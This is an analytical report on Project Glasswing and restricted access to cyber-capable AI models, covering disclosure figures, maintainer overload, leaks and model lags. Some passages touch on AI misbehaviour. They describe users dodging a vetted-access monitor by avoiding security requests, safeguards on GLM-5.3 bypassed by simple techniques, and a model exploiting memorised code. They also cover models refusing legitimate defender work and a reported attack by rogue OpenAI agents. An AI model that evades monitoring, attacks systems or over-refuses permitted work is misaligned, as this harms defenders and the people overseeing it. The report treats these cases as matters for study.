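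Project Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, CNA reported, and Anthropic had found 5,500 more in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 were rated high or critical. Anthropic based the partners' figure on a survey of a limited number of them and expected the true impact to be at least five times as large. That estimate is doubtful if the partners with the most to report were the most likely to answer.

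Most of the 129,000 flaws can't have become public CVEs between April and July. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month for the 13 firms together, or fewer than 2,000 over that period, and organisations around the world published 93,450 CVEs between January and early November 2026. Some of the flaws are probably still unpatched. Others may be in websites and internal systems, which customers don't install and for which companies seldom publish CVEs. Outsiders can't check these flaws or tell how many the partners have fixed.

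Mozilla's result is more useful because it is a count of repairs. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have put more time and money into the later search, so the model may not explain the whole difference. But Mozilla clearly completed the first four steps, and people who installed the new version got the fixes.

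Companies can also patch many vulnerabilities with public models. Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its code-scanning product, had used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It thought this was faster than open-source patching largely because the customers were fixing their own code. Restricted access to Mythos helps defenders less if a model already on sale can find many of the same flaws.

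### Open-source software: many findings, few recorded fixes

Anthropic has scanned open-source projects itself since before the launch, and outsiders can follow this part of Glasswing most closely. It publishes a dashboard with running totals and a ledger of individual findings. Early entries can be just a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of a flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match.

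*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, gives the dashboard's figures for 22 May. Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has audited Anthropic's disclosure ledger several times, most recently in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He first counted the fixes in June, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, when the ledger had not changed since May.

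| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 27 | 217 |

Garrity compares the 217 fixes with the 37,966 findings, a rate of about 0.6%, and calls this "a staggering failure". The dashboard's count of patches gives a rate of 1.7%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a flaw as patched if a patch appeared after Anthropic sent its report. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article that checks the audit against the dashboard, adds that this includes cases where the maintainers never replied.

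The recent trend also looks different depending on which count is used. The ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November, which Garrity takes as a sign that repairs had stalled. But in September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted 421 patches on the dashboard, and by November there were 629, a rise of 208. Anthropic has not kept its two records consistent, so outsiders have good reason to be wary of both, but repairs are unlikely to have almost stopped.

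Both percentages also use a total that includes tens of thousands of possible flaws nobody has checked. Maintainers can only fix flaws they know about, and Anthropic had reported 13% of its findings to them. Of the flaws it had reported, 12% had a patch in November, up from 6% in May. That is still low, since many of the reports were months old, but the biggest drop-off is between finding a possible flaw and reporting it.

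The audit contains very little information about the partners' own products. Garrity presents his figures as results for all of Glasswing, but Cornelißen points out that flaws Microsoft or Cisco finds and patches in its own software do not appear in Anthropic's ledger. A fix rate of 0.6% for open-source findings is therefore compatible with Mosk's result that large companies fixed reported flaws as fast as before. The companies have paid staff to do this work, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers.

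Both critics have interests of their own. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning service. He says his service has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them because he verifies each one before sending it. That rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because Anthropic works on a much larger scale and has been unable to verify every finding.

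### How accurate the findings are

Anthropic says that 94.2% of its findings are true positives, meaning real flaws. Garrity doubts this because the ledger lists 1,654 findings as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn, far more than it lists as fixed. Cornelißen explains that the rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms have reviewed, about 17% of the total. The rate also counts duplicates and flaws that the maintainers decided not to fix as valid, so a report can be a true positive and still be of no use to the person who receives it.

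The unreviewed findings could be less accurate than the reviewed ones. Anthropic prioritizes reviewing the findings that the model rates as most serious, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample.

The model also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. In September, Garrity compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's own figures from May show a similar pattern. Of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as that serious. Inflated ratings make it harder for busy maintainers to decide what to fix first.

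### The burden on maintainers

Open-source maintainers were receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports before Glasswing. Several told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to report bugs more slowly to give them time to write patches.

The best-documented case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In May its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received five Mythos findings labelled as confirmed. After hours of checking, his team concluded that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability.

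On 6 November Stenberg said he had since received a larger batch of 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the 34 he had looked at, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine still needed assessment. About three quarters of the 25 reports with a verdict were therefore wrong, and none described a serious flaw.

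This is far worse than a true-positive rate of 94.2% would suggest, but the two figures may cover different kinds of report. Garrity links the curl reports to a new service through which Anthropic sends findings that no person has checked. Curl is also only one project, and others may have had better results. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low or medium severity only in public, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Attackers can now read those reports too, so the overload creates a security risk as well as taking up volunteers' time.

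### Schneier's criticism and Anthropic's reply

In June, after Anthropic's first update, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and thought there was "something fishy" about the data. He considered it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

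Publishing details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so there is good reason to withhold them. By industry convention, a finder waits 90 days before publishing details, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. But this does not explain why Anthropic publishes so little about totals, since it could report how many flaws each partner has fixed without describing any of them. Schneier's doubts about the model itself are harder to support. In a US government test of how well models write exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Mosk. The test did not measure how well models find flaws, but Mozilla's experience suggests that Mythos was better at that too, at least compared with Opus 4.6.

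Anthropic attributes the low number of patches to a shortage of people to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, check for an existing fix and write a report. In May it had 827 confirmed serious vulnerabilities still to report. It also said that many patches were still to come because most reports were less than 90 days old, and that it had not counted some patches that maintainers released without an announcement. The rise from 97 patches to 629 suggests that this was partly right. But the number of findings waiting for review also grew, so the shortage lasted beyond the first few weeks.

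Anthropic has tried several remedies. It hired six security firms to check findings, and it supports a project that helps maintainers sort through reports. It also gave qualifying customers the tools its partners had used with Mythos. In October it launched the OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan of their code and judge the results themselves. By then Anthropic had identified more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000 of them. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings.

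Sending unchecked reports gets information to maintainers sooner, but it also leaves them with the checking that Anthropic could not keep up with. That may suit a large project whose paid staff want to decide for themselves what matters. For a volunteer, 45 reports, most of them wrong, may be worse than six good ones that arrive later.

The delay matters because other people will soon have similar models. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models from China performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier, according to Mosk. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, a comparable model would become available for anyone to download between August and November 2026. It may take longer, since one of the two, GLM-5.2, scored only 21.4 on the test where Mythos scored 57.2. Even so, Anthropic could easily still have thousands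 of flaws left to report when attackers become able to find them.

### Few exploited flaws: success or little danger?

Garrity has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026 by early November. Attackers are known to have exploited two of them. He takes this as evidence that the danger was overstated, but exploitation could also be this low because the programme worked.

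Suppose Anthropic finds 400 flaws and attackers exploit two of them within a year. Patches may have prevented attacks on another 38, or they may have made no difference because attackers would only ever have used those two. To know which happened, we would need to know what attackers would have done if nobody had patched anything.

Some of Mosk's results suggest that the extra flaws were not harmless. The Glasswing firms' flaws scored about the same after the launch as before on a widely used system that predicts how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the number of Glasswing firms' flaws with public exploit code grew roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers could therefore have used more of these flaws than they did.

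Attackers may already have had enough known flaws to exploit. In August, Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that many more CVEs were being published, but the number exploited was not growing from year to year. If attackers are limited by time and staff rather than by a shortage of known flaws, fixing one flaw may only lead them to use another. Defenders would then have to fix a large share of a system's flaws before attacks became less frequent.

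It is also too early to count all the attacks. The catalogues record when exploitation became publicly known, which can be long after it began. Many users install patches slowly, so some may still be running versions with flaws that Glasswing found in the spring. Neither Mosk's data nor Anthropic's show how many users have installed the fixes.

The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger could help show whether early access helped defenders. Their number rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 by November. Some may be flaws that Anthropic's scans found twice, but others are probably flaws that someone else found independently while Anthropic's report was waiting for review. If rediscovery is common among honest researchers, attackers are probably finding some of the same flaws, and each month of head start helps defenders more. Anthropic could make rediscovery measurable by publishing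 who else found each duplicate flaw and when.

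## How restricted capabilities reach outsiders

Project Glasswing's head start could last only until attackers had a model like Mythos Preview. Anthropic decided who got an account, but an outsider could still use somebody else's access, obtain a copy of the weights, or wait for another developer to release a similar model.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private channel on the chat service Discord had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Members of the channel collect information about unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the users proved their claim to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration.

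One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to Anthropic's systems. The group combined that access with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, to work out where to find the model. As far as anyone has reported, they got in through an outside company that Anthropic had trusted and didn't have to defeat the security of Anthropic's own servers.

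The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Its members said they were just curious, but Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that they avoided security work so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. If so, they had found a gap in the kind of monitoring that vetted-access programmes rely on, because a monitor that looks for dangerous requests wouldn't flag a request for a website. To catch such users, the developer has to check who is connecting and from where, as OpenAI later did for GPT-6 Cyber by accepting API requests only from approved networks by default.

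Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg's source claimed. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems. The source also said that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which Anthropic did not confirm.

The access lasted at least 14 days. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 23 April, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had it. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco) said the investigation was continuing and the full scope was unclear, and none of this coverage gives an end date. A developer can close an account within minutes once it knows which one to close. Anthropic's statement suggests that it learned of the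 problem from the press, so it probably didn't know about the access for most of the two weeks.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the companies involved probably had access. If each of 50 organisations gives the model to 60 people, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the formula for rare faults gives a 26% chance that at least one of them does so. With 200 organisations, roughly the number after Anthropic expanded the project in June, the chance is 70%.

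Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but that is a guess. The incident shows that an outsider could get in, which makes it more plausible that a well-funded intelligence service did too, though nobody has published evidence of it.

### The testers who opened Sora

People with legitimate access can also share it on purpose. In November 2024 OpenAI was letting selected artists try Sora, its first video generator, before the public launch. Some of them set up a web page on Hugging Face where anyone could make videos using the testers' access. In an open letter, they accused OpenAI of using artists for unpaid testing and publicity, and complained that they needed its approval to share their videos. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary.

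OpenAI suspended early access for all the artists about three hours after the page appeared. The company found out almost at once because the protesters wanted attention. The Mythos group, which wanted to stay unnoticed, kept its access for at least two weeks. Criminals would also try to stay unnoticed, so the Sora case is a poor guide to how fast a developer would stop them.

Stricter vetting would probably not have prevented the protest, because OpenAI had chosen real artists and their complaint was about how it treated them after they joined. Suspending everyone's access was a crude remedy, since it cut off testers who had done nothing wrong. That was an inconvenience for artists, but if Anthropic had done the same with Mythos Preview in April, it would have stopped about 50 organisations from looking for flaws in their software. A developer in that position has a reason to wait until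 it knows which account is responsible before suspending access.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta granted access case by case for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone on the forum 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the weights through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass copies of files directly to one another.

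Meta could not reverse this the way OpenAI closed Sora. A developer can refuse requests to a hosted model because they go through its servers, but anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer without the developer seeing their requests. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but that worked only where the site complied. BitTorrent has no central server from which to remove a file, and anyone who still has a copy can make more.

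AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer's classifiers work only while it controls access to the model, so a developer whose weights become public loses them too. A leak of weights therefore does more damage than a leaked password. One dishonest or careless person among thousands is enough to permanently end the restriction for everyone. Vetting researchers couldn't reduce that risk much, because Meta wanted many of them to have the files.

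Meta defended its approach after the leak and kept giving LLaMA to researchers. In July 2023 it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. LLaMA was weak by today's standards, so the leak may have done little harm. A leak of the weights of a model like Mythos Preview would be far more serious. The press reports describe the Discord group using Mythos on a hosted system and do not suggest that it copied the weights. If it had, Anthropic could not have ended the group's access by closing an account.

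### How far behind rival models are

Even perfect security would not stop another developer from building a similar model. Several groups had replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI finished releasing it. Researchers now measure the lag between closed and open-weight models by finding the older closed model that a new open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models in general capability by an average of only four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, or about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

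AISI measured cyber skills separately in July. It gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack on their own. Taking over its simulated company network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than an older and weaker Claude model. The upper end of the four-to-seven-month range comes from these results. It is based on fewer tests than the lower end, and the simulated networks had no defenders trying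 to stop the attack.

The lag ranged from six to ten months in 2025, so it seems to be shrinking. The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

AISI cautions that the earlier lags do not predict whether open-weight models will be as quick to repeat the jumps in cyber skill that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those jumps were among the largest it had seen. The results also do not cover other dangerous skills, such as those in biology.

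Other estimates of the lag are similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found open-weight models to be about 5.7 months behind the best closed models on offensive cyber tasks. Lyptus also found that the length of task the best models could manage had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. On those figures, open-weight models can manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

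### Anthropic's forecast and GLM-5.3

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June 2026, it predicted that many other AI companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse (Help Net Security, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*).

The first serious candidate came sooner, on 14 August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and in the meantime gave access only to selected security partners. This staged deployment ended with a release that Z.ai could not take back, and the company admitted that it would have no control over how people modified or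 used the model afterwards.

On 29 September, less than four months after the forecast, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) announced that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The paper reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards.

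Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai and the finding supports its decision to restrict Mythos. The headline of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, uses "nears", which is more cautious than "arrived". The forecast was also about many companies, and GLM-5.3 comes from one.

Independent tests suggest that GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview in some ways and behind it in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October result that puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios and that it completed three at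 least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and the model refused none of the tasks.

Irregular also found that when it planted vulnerabilities in open-source code, GLM-5.3 could often find them by comparing the altered code with the original, which it had memorized in training. Memorization played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Z.ai reports that the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but this score may overstate how well it would find new ones. Closed models also use memorized code in this way, so the comparison between models may be fairer than the scores themselves.

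An attacker can put ordinary users at risk with a model that doesn't equal Mythos at everything, though. Late in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

### How long the head start was

Let T be the number of days from the start of a programme until attackers have the capability. Let L be the number of days defenders need to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed. The useful length of the head start is:

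T − L

This is the period when defenders can start work on a new flaw and still finish before attackers have the tool. If the result is negative, they will finish too late even if they start on the first day.

The shortest plausible value of T for attackers in general is 63 days, the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April and the release of Claude Fable 5, the public form of Mythos 5, on 9 June. The head start ended that day if Fable 5's cyber safeguards failed. If they held, the release gave attackers nothing useful and T depends on rival models.

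No single published figure covers all of L, but *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two parts of it. For the Firefox fixes studied, the median delay between Mozilla publishing the corrected code and shipping it to users was 19 days. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates an organisation's computers automatically, typically takes seven days to get a patch to 90% of devices, and a forced restart follows on day 11.

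Suppose a fast software maker takes 30 days to find and confirm a flaw and write a fix, then 19 days to ship it, and its customers take 11 days to install it, for a total of 60 days. A slower one might take 30 days to find and confirm the flaw, then the conventional 90 days to release a patch, and its customers might take another 30 days to install it, for a total of 150.

| When attackers get the capability | T in days | Fast maker (L = 60) | Slow maker (L = 150) |
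|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 comes out and its safeguards fail | 63 | 3 | −87 |
| An open-weight model matches Mythos Preview after four months | 122 | 62 | −28 |
| Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights on its announced schedule | 143 | 83 | −7 |
| An open-weight model matches Mythos Preview after seven months | 214 | 154 | 64 |
| Rivals match it at the early end of Anthropic's forecast | 239 | 179 | 89 |

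If Fable's safeguards failed completely, even the fast maker had only three days to start. If they held and GLM-5.3 was the first comparable model, it had 83 days. The safeguards on the public version therefore added up to 80 days, which is longer than Anthropic kept the public out. The slow maker would have been too late either way, but only by a week if the safeguards held.

It is uncertain how well the safeguards held. On 2 June Anthropic said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards "that we have yet to develop", but it released Fable 5 a week later. The statement and the release are consistent if Fable 5 blocked most cyber work, which is easier than separating harmful requests from harmless ones. The tests by Fasano and colleagues are encouraging, but they used simple techniques, and skilled attackers have often got past the safeguards of leading models. T probably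 varied from person to person. A few experts may have got useful help from Fable 5 in June, while most criminals had to wait for an open-weight model. The directive that took Fable offline within days of its launch also gave defenders some extra time.

For the Discord group, T was zero. If a hostile government also got in the same way, defenders had no head start against it, though they still had one against everyone else.

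The time an organisation had also depends on when it got access. According to Mosk, the launch partners were using Mythos Preview in March, so some of them may have had up to five weeks more than the table shows. The 150 or so organisations that joined on 2 June had much less time. Fable 5 came out a week later, and Z.ai's planned release was 87 days away, which leaves 27 days for a fast maker and none for a slow one. For that expansion, Anthropic chose sectors such as healthcare and energy, where a fault can do great damage and updates are often slow.

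### When the patch reveals the flaw

The calculation counts installation as part of L because releasing a patch can make things worse until people install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out the flaw. This used to take skilled people a long time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the patch that would have stopped it. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

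Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much faster a model could turn patches into exploits. Given 18 Firefox patches, Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. For 21 flaws in the core of Windows, whose source code is secret, it produced eight full attacks that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. At the usual pace of Windows updates, it would have finished all eight before any device received the patch.

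These were laboratory tests. The Firefox exploits worked against the browser's JavaScript engine running outside the full browser, and a real attacker must also choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But the result with GLM-5.3 supports the same conclusion, and anyone can download that model.

Some of this danger existed before any rival caught up. With its safeguards turned off, the public model Claude Opus 4.8 managed two of the Firefox exploits but none of the full attacks on Windows. The head start gave defenders a period when attackers were slower at exploiting patches but could still do it.

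Once attackers have a capable model, each day between a patch's release and its installation is dangerous. Software makers can shorten that period. Mozilla, for example, has moved its smaller Firefox updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Software makers also hurry when a flaw is already under attack. Mosk cites research showing that such flaws stay unpatched for a median of nine days after the attack is detected, though some take far longer, which raises the mean to 34 days.

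Medical devices and industrial control systems are harder to protect because their owners can often install updates only during planned maintenance. If a hospital services a machine twice a year, a fix may wait six months. If finding the flaw and writing the fix takes another 30 days, L could reach 210 days. The hospital would then be 67 days too late for GLM-5.3, and a seven-month lag would have left it only four days to spare.

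## Who is left out, and what exclusion costs

Defenders outside the programmes had no head start of their own. They depended on patches from approved organisations, on public models that refused much security work, or on open-weight models. Restricting access therefore has drawbacks even when nothing leaks.

### Defenders who are refused or have to wait

In July 2026 Hugging Face needed to analyse data from the attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on it. According to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, leading US models declined to help because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI afterwards let Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme.

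Approval is much less useful once an attack has happened. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is quick for planned work but slow for a company whose systems are under attack, so companies have to apply before they are attacked. Hugging Face had staff who could switch to another model within days, but a small hospital probably has no such staff.

Other defenders get the same refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Language models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained security-sensitive terms. The refusals are a bigger problem for AI agents working alone, because they can't stop to explain what they are doing.

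Defenders also had to wait for the strongest models. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic was working on a formal application process but gave no date for it. The shortest plausible head start for defenders was the period between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, which lasted only slightly more than two months. An organisation that gained access in June had therefore missed most of it.

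The developers publish little that would show how common refusals and delays are.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | More than 200 companies and governments with Mythos Preview by June; no later total | 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September |
| Applied or refused | No figure | No figure |
| Target waiting time | Two days for Defense Access, two weeks for Red Team Access, none for Specialized Access | No figure |
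| Actual waiting time | Red Team reviews were running late; no figure | No figure |
| Wrongly refused | Expected "occasionally"; no rate | No figure |

OpenAI's total, from its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), is hard to interpret without the number of applicants. If 2,500 applied, OpenAI approved most of them, but if 20,000 applied, it had yet to approve nine in ten. In July, Anthropic told applicants that it expected to decline some eligible people by mistake and was trying to reduce such errors.

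Nobody appears to have surveyed defenders who were refused access. Either company could ask its rejected applicants whether they gave up, used a weaker tool or moved to a Chinese model, and publish the answers.

### Rivals of the chosen partners

Axios pointed out that competitive advantage in cybersecurity used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, but now also depends on access to models. In a Financial Times commentary, *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity*, Richard Waters wrote, for example, that if a software company can't assure customers that its products have been "Mythos-vetted", rivals that can will have a big advantage.

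Some approved companies seem to have gained a lot. The security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with the five to ten it usually finds in a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). That is one company's own count, and the company may have searched harder than usual. Approval can also be good publicity. When Anthropic admitted the security company ArmorCode to its verification programme in August, the trade press covered it (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*).

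The two developers also compete with some of the firms that apply to them for access. Anthropic sells Claude Security and OpenAI offers Codex Security, both of which search customers' code for flaws. A start-up with a similar product may need its competitor's permission to use the best model. There is no public evidence that either company has refused a rival for commercial reasons, but outsiders would find such a refusal hard to detect.

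Lacking access may be less of a disadvantage than it looks. O'Connor and Roccia, writing for the security training organisation SANS, told people worried about Mythos that "you could already do this" with the tools they had. This is true of some tasks, but Mozilla found far more flaws with Mythos Preview than it had with Claude Opus 4.6. No published study has measured whether companies without access lost customers.

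### Smaller organisations and poorer countries

*Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), a paper on what these models mean for Africa, found no African organisation among those with access to Mythos in June. It says a private US company made this decision and no African government could change it. It also warns that when equivalent models spread, attackers will benefit first, since they need nobody's approval. Outsiders can't check whether any African organisation has gained access since, because Anthropic has not named most of the organisations that have it.

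Anthropic did admit organisations in more than fifteen countries that month, but each had to meet strict security requirements, as Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026) reported. Such requirements help prevent leaks like the one through Anthropic's contractor, but they also favour organisations that already have good security over those that most need help.

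Mosk notes that Chinese firms and Russian firms such as Yandex and Kaspersky could not get Mythos Preview at all. Their exclusion also harms their customers. Someone in Kenya or Germany who owns a Chinese router goes without any fixes its maker could have made by using the model to look for flaws.

Allied countries have a related worry. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the capabilities that justify restrictions are the same ones allied defenders need and want to control themselves. It proposes schemes that would prioritize national cybersecurity agencies, critical infrastructure operators and incident responders.

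*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that people who are shut out and have no approved alternative will use AI through informal channels that nobody oversees, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or move to providers outside Western regulation. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 fits the last of these outcomes, though one company's choice in an emergency doesn't show a general shift.

That alternative may also be getting weaker. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of their latest models, and Alibaba released its newest flagship without the weights, after China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. People can still use copies of GLM-5.3, but defenders who rely on Chinese models may not get an equally useful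 successor. Attackers might not get one either, so restrictions in both countries could lengthen the next head start.

Publishing weights would not fully solve the problem either. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), points out that people may still be unable to use an openly licensed system if they lack the data, computing power and expertise to run it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an estimate that the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15%. For a small bank without its own servers, a subsidised account on a hosted model may be more useful than a free download.

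### Researchers who can't check the claims

Outside researchers did not get access to Mythos Preview. Waters notes that Anthropic did not fully disclose the tests behind its warning about the model, which made the warning difficult to validate. Government institutes and some other testers did examine the model, so Anthropic's claims were not the only evidence, but Anthropic chose the non-government testers.

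Secrecy about membership also made it harder for Mosk to find comparison firms that definitely had no access. Anthropic could have given the full list to a researcher in confidence.

Individual researchers have been able to apply for Defense Access since October. Access to that tier would not be enough to check Anthropic's claims about attacks, because its safeguards block most offensive work and the higher tiers are open only to organisations. By contrast, anyone can download and test GLM-5.3.

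### Narrow or wide access

Anthropic said it began with few users because adequate safeguards did not yet exist. In April, it ruled out releasing Mythos-class models until those safeguards existed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI*. Anthropic thought a slower approach was needed to restrain an arms race with hackers who use AI.

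A week after Mythos Preview, OpenAI set out the opposite view in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Instead, it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams using "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, and to automate these over time. Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*). Two weeks later, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company did not want to reserve cyber defence for "the Fortune 50". CNN quoted her in a report on OpenAI's decision to open its programme to vetted bodies at every level of US government (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*).

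OpenAI's practice was closer to Anthropic's than these statements suggest. The April post that promised wide access also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber. Because this model refused less, OpenAI offered it only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The thousands of individuals would get ordinary models with fewer interruptions. In May OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber only as a "limited preview", according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), and it later restricted GPT-6 Cyber even more.

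This was at least partly consistent, since OpenAI could reasonably open its general models to many defenders while restricting one it had trained to refuse fewer security requests. But its criteria were less objective than it had promised. It now also considers whether an applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". An identity check cannot establish that, so OpenAI has to make the kind of central judgement it had objected to. By the end of 2026, the two companies differed mainly in which models and safeguards each tier received.

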